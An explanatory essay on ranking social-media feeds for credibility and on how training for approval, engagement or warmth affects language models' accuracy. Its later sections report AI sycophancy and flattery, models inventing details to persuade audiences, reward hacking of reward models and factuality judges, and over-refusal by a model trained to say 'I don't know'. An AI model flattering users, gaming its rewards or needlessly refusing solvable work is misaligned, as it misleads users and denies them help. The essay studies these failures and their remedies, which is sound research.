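Software can score every post within seconds. *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection* (Bayiz, Amini and Topcu, 2026) combines such a score with Community Notes. It defines a post's credibility as the probability that a randomly chosen human rater would judge it not to be misinformation. A language model first reads the post alongside related news articles and labels it credible or not. The formula counts this label as a note with 10 ratings, and real notes gradually outweigh it.

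Suppose the model labels a post credible, so the post starts with a credibility score of 1. A contributor then writes a note calling the post misleading, and 30 people rate the note helpful and 10 unhelpful. The formula counts the 10 unhelpful ratings as votes for the post and adds 10 more for the model's label, which makes 20 votes out of 50, or a score of 0.4. Without the model's label, the score would be 10 out of 40, or 0.25.

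This is a sensible way to combine a fast signal with a slow one, but Bayiz and colleagues count every rating equally, so they lose the protection that Community Notes gets from requiring agreement across camps. If 100 people from one camp approve a note against an accurate post, the post's credibility falls to 0.09, even though X would not have displayed the note.

The model's labels are also often wrong. Bayiz and colleagues tested several versions on 1,165 claims that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated. The best one, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, reached an F1 score of 79%, a measure that combines the share of its "misinformation" labels that were right with the share of the misinformation it found. News articles helped when they dated from the same period as the claim. For older claims, the system could retrieve only recent, mostly irrelevant articles, which made its labels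 worse. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models would probably do better, but they would still have few articles to check a post against if it described something that happened ten minutes ago.

### Choosing the weight

Once every post has a credibility score, the designer can add it to the engagement score:

total = v + α × c

Here v is the engagement score, c is the probability that the post is accurate, and α is the weight on accuracy. In the earlier example, the accurate post had an engagement score of 0.20 and the false one 0.54. Suppose the system gives them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.20 of being accurate. The accurate post comes first if

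0.20 + 0.95α > 0.54 + 0.20α

which is true when α is above 0.34 / 0.75, or about 0.45.

| Weight α | Accurate post | False post | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.54 | False |
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.59 | False |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.64 | Accurate |
| 1 | 1.15 | 0.74 | Accurate |

The weight needed depends on how well the signal separates the posts. If the signal were weaker and gave them probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, α would have to exceed 1.7. But a high weight can fill the feed with safe trivia. A post stating that Paris is the capital of France might have an engagement score of 0.02 and a 0.99 probability of being accurate, and it would overtake the useful accurate post once α passed 4.5.

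A heavier weight also magnifies errors in the signal. Suppose the designer uses source quality ratings for c, and an expert gives a publisher 0.9 when it deserves 0.3. With α at 0.5, every article from that publisher gets an undeserved 0.30 points, which is more than the accurate post's entire engagement score. The designer also has to decide how to score jokes, opinions and holiday photographs, which make no factual claim. A score of zero would push them far down the feed. Under Bayiz and colleagues' definition, they would mostly score high, because few raters would call them misinformation.

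Suppose that users always see the first post and go on to the second 80% of the time. With the false post first, expected engagement is 0.54 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.70 and expected credibility is 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.96. Putting the accurate post first lowers expected engagement by about 10%, to 0.63, and raises expected credibility by about 16%, to 1.11.

A feed of 50 posts can be ordered in far more ways than the two possible for a pair. Each value of α picks an order that no other order beats on both engagement and credibility, which economists call Pareto optimal. Raising α from zero traces a curve from the pure engagement feed to the pure credibility feed. The first gains in credibility sacrifice little engagement. If two posts have engagement scores of 0.30 and 0.29, and the second is far more likely to be true (0.9 against 0.2), a weight of 0.015 is enough to swap them. Later gains sacrifice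 more engagement, because the feed must demote posts that are much more popular than their replacements.

Bayiz and colleagues traced these curves for simulated feeds made from X posts from 2021 to 2024. For each feed they took the 50 most-liked of 100 recent posts and used the logarithm of likes as the engagement score. They compared the best possible curve with one that an outsider could achieve, for example with a browser extension, without knowing the platform's scores. The outsider's method rewards credibility and penalizes each place a post moves from its original position. For a user who sees about five posts per visit, this method came within 4% of the best possible curve on both measures. For a user who sees about 20, the gap was larger, but no more than 7%. The gap grows because the method penalizes swapping posts 40 and 41 as much as swapping the first two, although few people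 reach post 40.

These curves are not forecasts of what a platform would lose. Every post in the data had attracted at least one note, so the feeds contained far more disputed material than a normal feed does. Nobody used the re-ranked feeds, and likes collected under the old order are a rough guide to how people would behave under a new one.

A designer can also describe the trade-off in words and let a language model do the ranking. Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues tried this on YouTube recommendations in *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (2026). They gave three models summaries of the last ten videos a person had watched and the 30 that YouTube suggested next, and asked the models to reorder the suggestions. When told only to match the viewer's interests, two of the models moved conspiratorial and extreme videos up the list for viewers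 with right-leaning histories. With higher positions weighted more heavily, such videos made up 0.35 of the first five suggestions, compared with 0.20 in YouTube's own order.

In a second set of instructions, the researchers told the models to diversify the list and demote such videos, which lowered the figure to between 0.10 and 0.15. The new lists matched viewers' interests less well than the unrestricted ones, but at least as well as YouTube's. No viewers saw the new lists, and YouTube may do better on goals the researchers could not observe, such as watch time.

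Conspiratorial or extreme videos are not always false, and software is poor at identifying them. Ghasemian and colleagues' classifier caught 88% of the videos that human reviewers considered problematic, but only 62% of the videos it flagged really were. The reviewers often disagreed with each other too. The rarer problematic videos are, the larger the share of flags that are wrong. A classifier that catches 88% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest would be right about 61% of its flags if 15% of all videos were problematic, but only 15% of its flags if 2% were. This is a reason to use automated scores to demote posts rather than remove them, since a wrongly demoted post can still recover if people find it.

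### What happened with real users

The clearest evidence that ranking changes what people click on comes from an experiment researchers ran with the search engine DuckDuckGo. It covered more than 463,000 pages of results about Russia's invasion of Ukraine, all of which included links to Russian state media. The researchers randomly assigned each page to keep its usual order, show those links lower down, or include one of several kinds of added information.

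| Change to the results page | Effect |
|---|---|
| Strong demotion of state media | Clicks on state media fell from 5.84% of pages to 2.90% |
| Weaker demotion | Clicks on state media fell by nearly 30% |
| Panels with facts or warnings | No significant change in clicks on state media |
| Box of related news stories | 40% more clicks on news, no significant change in clicks on state media |

Demotion did not make people more likely to leave without clicking anything. The panels failed even though Community Notes cut reposts by 46%, possibly because a note addresses a specific post, while the panels carried the same general message on every page. The experiment used source ratings and measured clicks, so it does not show what users came to believe. People searching for news about a war may pay more or less attention to the order of items than people scrolling through a feed.

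The largest independent test of alternative feeds is the one that Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran around the 2024 American election. They recruited 9,386 people who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer and had them install a browser extension, which could reorder, remove or add posts before they appeared. Between September 2024 and February 2025, a control group kept the platforms' usual rankings and everyone else got one of five alternatives:

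- Uprank Bridging promoted posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic did the same and also demoted insults and outrage.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions.
- Diverse Approval replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
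- Add News inserted stories from 95 credible and politically varied news sources, matched to the user's interests.

On average, the five alternatives slightly reduced polarisation. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Stray and colleagues compare this with a long-term rise of about 0.6 points a year. People spent 22 seconds less per day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X, so changing a platform's ranking does not have to reduce engagement. Users reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations.

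The five rankings had no significant effect on news knowledge. This is unsurprising for four of them because, like the diversified feed on Bluesky, they selected for tone or for appeal across party lines, not for accuracy.

Add News is the closest of the five to an accuracy signal, because it chose stories by the quality of their source. News made up to 15% of the feed. This group had one of the largest reductions in polarisation, 0.044 standard deviations, but also the largest fall in user experience, 0.068. Stray and colleagues do not know why user experience fell, but suggest that negative news may have upset people, or that the news may have displaced posts from accounts they had chosen to follow. Knowledge of the news did not improve significantly in this group either.

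That result counts against the idea that adding reliable news to a feed is enough to inform people, but the test was limited. The extension could not change what people saw on their phones, where most social media use happens, and only 3,739 people across the whole experiment answered the final survey. Participants may also have heard the main news elsewhere, since the experiment ran during a presidential election. An earlier experiment did make beliefs more accurate by giving people incentives to follow news accounts. Those participants chose to follow the accounts, and may have read the stories more closely than people whose browser extension inserted them into the feed.

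## What training on approval and engagement does to an assistant's accuracy

People often tell an assistant what they believe when they ask it a question, and if they are wrong, the assistant can correct them or agree with them. Researchers call an answer sycophantic when it agrees with or flatters the user at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. Training on approval can produce far more sycophancy than the raters' own choices would suggest, because it magnifies small differences in score.

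### How training magnifies a small preference

Suppose a user says that people use only 10% of their brains, which is false. Raters compare an answer that agrees with one that corrects the user, and 60% choose the agreeing one. The Bradley-Terry formula puts the agreeing answer's score ahead by ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Reinforcement learning, with a penalty of strength β for leaving the original model, then changes the odds of agreeing to:

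new odds = old odds × 1.5^(1/β)

With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by 1.5^10, or about 58. A model that used to agree half the time now agrees about 98% of the time, even though four raters in ten preferred the correction.

The result depends heavily on how often the original model agreed, and the same formula favours the truth if most raters do:

| Original model agrees | After training, if 60% of raters prefer agreement | After training, if 60% prefer the correction |
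|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 2% |
| 10% | 87% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 37% | 0.02% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 0.002% |

A model that almost never endorsed a misconception before training remains fairly unlikely to endorse it afterward, so the risk is greatest on questions the original model answered inconsistently.

The calculation applies a result proved in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) for an idealised version of preference training, in which the reward model reproduces the raters' choices exactly and training finds the best possible policy. Real reward models learn from limited data, and real training stops early, so the 98% figure is not a forecast for any product.

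The calculation also assumes that all agreeing answers get one score and all corrections another. If scores vary within each kind, a few unusually appealing answers can determine whether training makes agreement more common. Suppose every correction scores 0, 99% of agreeing answers score −0.2, and the remaining 1% score 1. Agreeing answers score worse on average, and light training with β at 1 multiplies the odds of agreement by 0.84. With β at 0.1, the high-scoring 1% outweigh the rest, and training multiplies the odds of agreement by about 220. A company that tested only the lightly trained version would conclude that its reward model discouraged sycophancy.

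### What raters and reward models prefer

The evidence that human preferences reward sycophancy comes largely from Sharma, Tong and colleagues' *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They tested five assistants: two versions of Claude, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. All five praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, most for Llama 2 and least for GPT-4. When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants repeated the mistake in their analysis, although they could identify the real poet when asked.

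To find out whether human feedback was partly responsible, Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had used for training. A language model labelled each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic, and a statistical model estimated how well each feature predicted the rater's choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors.

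No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Under the formula above, with β at 0.1, even a 56% preference for agreement would take a model from agreeing half the time to agreeing 92% of the time. The same data also favoured truthful answers. That preference reinforces the one for agreement when the user is right but conflicts with it when the user is wrong, in which case the net effect can favour either answer.

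Sharma and colleagues tested that conflict directly with 266 misconceptions and the reward model behind Claude 2. To make the test hard, they chose the most appealing of 4,096 drafts as the answer agreeing with each misconception. The reward model scored this answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction higher if the correction also explained why the user was wrong, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still won 45% of the time. Crowd workers, who could not look anything up, also tended to choose the explained correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

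Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. Using it to pick the best of up to 32 drafts made the assistant less likely to repeat a user's wrong answer or credit a poem to the wrong poet the user had named. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, biased feedback and these poem misattributions became more common. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

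Shapira and colleagues found a similar mixture in publicly available reward models. They took factual questions that each included a user's mistaken belief, and for each question generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When the researchers had a model write several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the rest. The reward model's average scores therefore predicted where optimisation would increase sycophancy, so developers can test for this before training.

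Raters may favour an answer that agrees with a user's misconception, either out of politeness or because they share the misconception. If sharing it matters, sycophancy should get worse when users rate answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but have not tested it. A thumbs-up button in a chat service collects this kind of rating.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

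On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon shared examples of it praising poor business ideas and endorsing decisions to stop taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28 and published a post on May 2 explaining what had gone wrong.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations may sometimes make sycophancy worse.

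OpenAI did not publish the reward weights, but invented numbers show how adding a signal can reverse the direction of training. Suppose the main reward scores corrections 0.3 higher than agreement, while user ratings score agreement 0.41 higher than corrections. Suppose also that the model starts out agreeing half the time and that β is 0.1. If ratings make up 30% of the total reward, corrections lead by about 0.09 and the model's agreement rate falls to about 30%. If ratings make up 60%, agreement leads by about 0.13 and the rate rises to about 78%. The direction reverses when ratings make up about 42% of the total.

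OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and in an A/B test, which compared the old and new versions on a small share of users, people seemed to like the new one. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that could confirm their impression, and it released the update because of the positive test results. The A/B test could not have shown whether the testers were right, because it measured users' approval, which the new reward had been raising.

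Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the metrics looked good. It also planned to give more weight to testers' impressions and to let some users try new versions early. Its account gave no figures for how much sycophancy had risen or whether factual errors had become more common. Shapira and colleagues consider such reports consistent with their theory, but the update changed several things at once, so the effect of the thumbs-up signal can't be isolated.

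### A chatbot tuned for engagement

Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe in detail how Meta tuned a chatbot for engagement. The model powers the AI characters that users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger can create and chat with. The team built 15 versions, starting from Meta's Llama 3.1, seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight afterwards.

Most of the reward came from paid annotators, who judged which of two replies was more engaging. The team also trained models to predict what users would do. One, p(continue), estimated the chance that a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes of a reply, and another, p(thumb up), the chance that the user would give the reply a thumbs-up.

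Nie and colleagues concluded that these predictions were unsuitable as a direct reward. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them good night, so the reward would have encouraged flattery, which the team likened to ChatGPT's sycophancy problem. Users also seldom rewarded a clarifying question, even when it led to a better answer later, so the prediction favoured long replies over questions. The team used the two predictions only to help choose examples for the model to imitate.

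After the launch, the team compared each new version with the current one in a week-long A/B test. They measured how regularly users engaged at all (breadth) and how much the users who engaged did so (depth). Seven of the eight versions improved on the model they replaced. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

Version 12 was the exception. On conversations with ordinary users, the reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50–65%. Yet engagement breadth hardly changed (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%. On conversations with Meta's own testers, the reward model scored the new replies higher only 43.7% of the time. Version 12 had learned to score well on one kind of conversation without becoming more engaging, as Goodhart's law predicts. Emoji use also jumped around that time. The team now treats a win rate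 above 65% as a warning.

That limit keeps a faulty proxy from harming engagement, but it does not protect accuracy. Nie and colleagues list no test of truthfulness or sycophancy among their benchmarks or main production measures. They tracked reply length, emojis, positive sentiment, needless refusals and preachiness, among other things.

Meta did test general knowledge and reasoning, and version 7 did worse than the Llama model it came from. Its score fell from 83.6% to 79.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 46.7% to 39.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 68.0% to 50.5% on a set of hard mathematics problems. Training for engagement may not be the cause, since retraining a model for casual chat can weaken other skills whatever the reward. The published scores also stop at version 7, before the model began to learn from the public's conversations. Meta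 has therefore shown that a company can raise a chatbot's engagement steadily for months, but it has not shown how this affected the accuracy of the chatbot's answers.

### Training on votes

In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) tried to isolate the effect of popularity on smaller models using votes from Reddit, where users vote comments up or down. They trained a reward model on about 360,000 comments to predict whether a comment would earn at least 40% of the score of the comment it answered. It was right about 71% of the time. They then used it to train six language models, once on ordinary chat prompts and once on Reddit conversations.

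They measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people to repeat common misconceptions. The scores below are not percentages, and a less negative number is better:

| Model | Before training | Trained on chat prompts | Trained on Reddit conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 1B | −23.3 | −34.6 | −31.1 |
| Falcon 7B | −21.6 | −35.1 | −38.4 |
| Llama 8B | −23.0 | −36.2 | −31.0 |
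| Pythia 70M | −17.5 | −19.4 | −5.4 |
| Pythia 1B | −23.2 | −37.4 | −5.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B | −26.8 | −34.9 | −21.0 |

All six models became less truthful after training on chat prompts. That condition included no Reddit posts, so the models could not simply have copied Reddit's errors. Their MMLU scores fell by no more than one percentage point, which suggests they had not lost much general knowledge. Scott and Roberts conclude that the reward itself favours popular misconceptions over facts.

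They also write that factuality fell in every condition, but in their own table the three Pythia models scored better after training on Reddit conversations. The two smallest finished with almost identical scores, −5.435 and −5.436, which may mean that training damaged their output in the same way rather than making both truthful.

The experiment has other weaknesses. The models are small and mostly old, and the Pythia models did no better than random guessing on MMLU. The experiment also had no comparison group trained the same way on an unrelated reward, so the training method itself may have caused some of the decline. Sycophancy fell in five of the six models trained on chat prompts, so training for popularity may have reduced truthfulness in some way other than by making the models agree with users.

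### Training to win over an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, to write text that an audience would choose. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each item, a model wrote two drafts. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, commented on the drafts and picked one. The researchers then trained the model on the winning drafts. In a second version of the method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

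The audience never saw the product description or the news article, so it had no direct way to notice an invented detail. Despite instructions to stay truthful, one trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material, and another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article gave the toll as at least 78.

GPT-4o checked the new texts against the sources, and human reviewers agreed with 18 of the 20 verdicts they examined for each kind of falsehood. With the second training method, the share of texts containing false claims changed as follows:

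| False claims in | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Campaign statements | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

The paper's best-known figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is Qwen's result for social media posts, an increase from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. On the same task, Llama's posts became both more accurate and more popular.

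The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, income and similar facts instead of by a biography, misleading sales pitches still increased, by 18% on average. False claims in campaign statements did not change on average, and false claims in social media posts rose in only one of four combinations of model and training method. The increase in misleading sales pitches is therefore the more robust finding.

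In a test with human participants, 520 of 925 choices (56%) favoured the trained Llama's product descriptions over the original model's. Readers who know the subject might reject invented claims that a simulated audience misses, but the researchers did not test this by training a model on human choices.

### Training for a warmer tone

Training an assistant to adopt a manner that users may like can reduce its accuracy, even when nobody trains it on approval. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) had the chatbot's side of 3,667 real exchanges rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. They fine-tuned five models on the rewritten exchanges, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, and compared each with its original version on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories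 and medicine.

The warm models made more errors on all four sets. The increase averaged 7.4 percentage points, ranging from 4.9 on general knowledge to 8.6 on medicine. (The paper's abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points.) The gap between the warm and original models widened to 11 points when the user stated a false belief and to 11.9 when the user expressed sadness.

Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. Warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model on one test. They also gave shorter answers, but this accounted for little of the difference in errors. When the researchers retrained two of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Instructing a model to be warm,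 without retraining it, also tended to raise errors, though less consistently.

A developer running the standard tests would not have noticed the problem, because the models still had the knowledge but used it less when a user was upset or mistaken. The rewritten answers were supposed to keep their content, so the models probably did not learn specific falsehoods from them. They may instead have picked up a wider habit from human writing, in which warm people often soften unwelcome truths. The study does not establish how much warmth a company's usual preference training adds, so the size of the effect in commercial products is unknown.

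### When approval makes answers more accurate

Raters generally dislike answers they can see are wrong, so preference training also removes errors. OpenAI reported that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3, the model it was built from. Shapira and colleagues found that stronger optimisation made answers less sycophantic on the 60–70% of questions where they found no reward for agreement.

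Some sycophancy also comes from other stages of training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 snapshots of five model families, taken at stages from initial training on text to the finished assistant. Models that had not been trained on human preferences already moved towards an answer suggested by someone in the prompt, and moved further when that person was a professor than when they were an unreliable stranger.

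Models fresh from initial training rarely abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, and every later snapshot did so more often. This increase had already appeared after fine-tuning on example answers, before any training on preferences. Preference training then made the behavior less common in the Tülu 3 family and more common in the OLMo 2 family. A company that blames its reward model for sycophancy may therefore need to look at its example answers too.

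Newer assistants appear to resist users' errors better. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies to fewer than 6% of prompts designed to provoke them, compared with 14.5% for GPT-4o. Yao and colleagues explain that such a drop can occur because suggestions influence the model less or because the model favors its own answer more strongly. A suggestion changes the model's answer only if its influence exceeds the model's lead, which is the log of the odds between its own answer and the suggested one. If a model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and the user's 20%, the lead is ln 4, or about 1.4, and a suggestion with an influence of 2 overturns it. If training raises the split to 99% and 1%, the lead becomes 4.6, and a suggestion with the same influence fails.

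Later training multiplied the lead by 2 to 20 in the models tested, while accuracy on most of the tests changed by only a few points. The larger lead makes wrong answers as well as right ones harder to change, even when a user correctly points out a mistake. These were multiple-choice tests, mainly on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that answered without reasoning first, so these results may differ in current assistants. To tell whether a model has better judgement or just resists all corrections, a developer has to measure both how often it accepts valid corrections and how often it rejects false ones.

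## Training an assistant to be truthful

Where an answer key exists, a developer can reward right answers instead of raters' approval. But an assistant rewarded only for right answers learns to guess.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer or a blank earns 0, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Suppose two models know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. Model A abstains on the other 40, while Model B guesses and gets 10 of them right. Model B scores 70 and Model A scores 60, although Model B has made 30 false statements and Model A has made none.

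Some false statements, or hallucinations, arise earlier, when a model learns to predict text. Birthdays, unlike grammar, follow no pattern that a model can learn. Under simplified assumptions, Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has had only this training will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to abstain, but developers choose between models using benchmarks, most of which give no credit for abstaining. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong but still scored slightly higher for accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors.

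The traditional remedy is to deduct points for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs 3. A model that is 60% sure expects

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−3) = −0.6

from answering, so it should abstain. It breaks even when p − 3(1 − p) = 0, which means p = 75%. In general, a penalty of L sets the threshold at L / (1 + L), so a penalty of 1 gives 50% and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. With a penalty of 3, Model A still scores 60 but Model B falls to −20.

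Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, so that a model can adjust to it. They tested a simple method for reducing errors, in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. GPT-5's wrong answers on SimpleQA fell from about 44% to 14%, but its right answers also fell, from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. When the question stated a penalty of 1, the same method raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30.

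### Rewarding "I don't know"

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies a penalty for wrong answers in training as well as in testing. The reward is +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which puts the threshold for answering at 50% confidence. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to the same question and makes those that beat the group's average reward more likely. Abstaining therefore becomes more common when every other attempt is wrong, and rarer when most attempts are right. If abstaining also earned −1, the model could not learn to abstain rather than answer wrongly.

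They trained two small models, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Meta's Llama family, on one set of questions and tested them on four. The results for Llama, which could consult retrieved documents, average out as follows:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Imitating correct answers | 41.1% | 58.9% | 0.0% |
| Imitating "I don't know" on questions it kept failing (R-Tuning) | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% |
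| Right-or-wrong reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Compared with the right-or-wrong reward, TruthRL lowered the share of right answers by about 8 percentage points and the share of wrong answers by 29. It is therefore the better choice for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good.

Training a model to abstain can also make it decline questions it could answer. Wei and colleagues tested the trained Llama models on school mathematics problems. The untrained model had solved 83.0% of them, but the R-Tuning version declined to answer 91.3%. It had probably learned to produce the phrase "I don't know" without learning when to use it. The TruthRL version abstained on 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

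Wei and colleagues also tried rewarding abstention with +0.5 or −0.5, and concluded that 0 gave the best balance. But they measured balance as right answers minus wrong ones, which also values abstention at 0. If an abstention is worth half a right answer, the model trained with +0.5 scores higher, 51.6 to 49.2. The best reward depends on how much errors harm the people who will use the assistant.

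### Letting the user set the threshold

Errors do more harm in a pharmacy than in a pub quiz, so a fixed penalty will not suit everyone. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to follow a confidence target in the prompt, such as a request to answer only if it is at least 80% likely to be right. During training, the penalty for a wrong answer is p / (1 − p), where p is the target, so a target of 80% gives a penalty of 4.

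An earlier team had tried this and found that the target didn't affect the model's behavior. He and colleagues traced the failure to a step in GRPO that divides rewards by their spread within each group. Suppose half the attempts are wrong and half are abstentions. With a target of 50%, the rewards are −1 and 0, each 0.5 from their average. With a target of 90%, they are −9 and 0, each 4.5 from their average. Dividing these differences by the spread gives −1 and +1 in both cases, so the model is trained the same way whatever target the user sets. He and colleagues removed the division and gradually scaled down the largest penalties, which would otherwise have dominated training.

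Raising the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy target from 10% to 90% increased abstentions from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the questions it answered from about 68% to 81%, still short of the target. A 30-billion-parameter version met its targets on competition mathematics, but fell short by an average of 37 percentage points on a checked version of SimpleQA. A model can detect a faulty calculation by redoing it, but it may have no comparable way to check an obscure date.

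### Rewarding calibrated confidence

An assistant can also state how sure it is and leave the decision to the user. Right-or-wrong rewards do not encourage this. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes that they can worsen calibration even while accuracy improves, because a confident guess and a cautious one earn the same. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added the Brier score, the squared-error penalty used for forecasts:

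reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence. If the model has a probability p of being right and q equals p, its expected reward is p², which rises with accuracy. Stating its confidence accurately also earns the model more reward. For example, a model that is right 90% of the time averages 0.81 if its stated confidence is 90%, but only 0.65 if its stated confidence is 50% for every answer.

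A logarithmic penalty for misplaced confidence also rewards honest forecasts, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that it could teach a model to give wrong answers on purpose. A model with an even chance of being right would score 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19, on average. It could score 0 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence.

*CalibraRL* (2026) factors the model's confidence into the reward for an answer, and bases the reward for abstaining on how often the model's other attempts at the question were right. It reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 30.8% across two models and three sets of questions.

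All these methods need a numerical measure of confidence. Assistants more often hedge in words, and a developer can't score "possibly" without deciding what probability it stands for. An assistant that adds "possibly" to every sentence may avoid penalties for overconfidence without helping users know which sentences to doubt.

### Checking long answers against sources

No answer key covers every claim in a biography or a medical explanation, so developers can use a language model as the judge. The judge splits an answer into claims, searches the web for evidence and counts the claims it can support. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found that models quickly learn to exploit such a judge. A model can raise the share of its claims that are correct by saying less, but if the reward also rises with the number of correct claims, the model can add true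 but irrelevant ones. When asked who Leon Wildes was, one model said he was an immigration attorney and then listed correct facts about immigration law.

The team, at Meta, combined three terms to prevent this:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × B

F is the number of supported claims, and T is the total number of claims. B is 1 if another model rates the answer above one from the original assistant, and 0 otherwise. The second term rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance. On six tests, the trained model's share of unsupported claims fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points, it gave 23% more correct facts, and its answers were no less helpful.

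The weight on detail, λ, also determines how many errors the developer will accept. Suppose one answer makes nine claims, all correct, and another makes 39, of which 30 are correct. The first term is higher for the short answer, at 0.90 against 0.75. Once λ exceeds about 0.13, the sum of the first two terms is higher for the long answer, despite its nine errors.

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used a stricter reward, which is 1 if the judge finds no contradiction between the whole answer and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. The model's hallucination rate in long answers fell by 39.3%, while it made nearly as many correct claims as before, probably in part because it was penalized for drifting from the original model. The reward could have led to very short answers, because if each claim has a 95% chance of being right, an answer with five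 claims is entirely right 77% of the time, but one with 20 claims only 36% of the time. The model's score on a test of general helpfulness fell by 1.4%, compared with 22.8% for a model trained on a graded claim-checking score.

A judge that checks only for contradictions will pass an invented detail that appears in none of the documents. Judges of both types also reward agreement with published pages, even when the pages are wrong.

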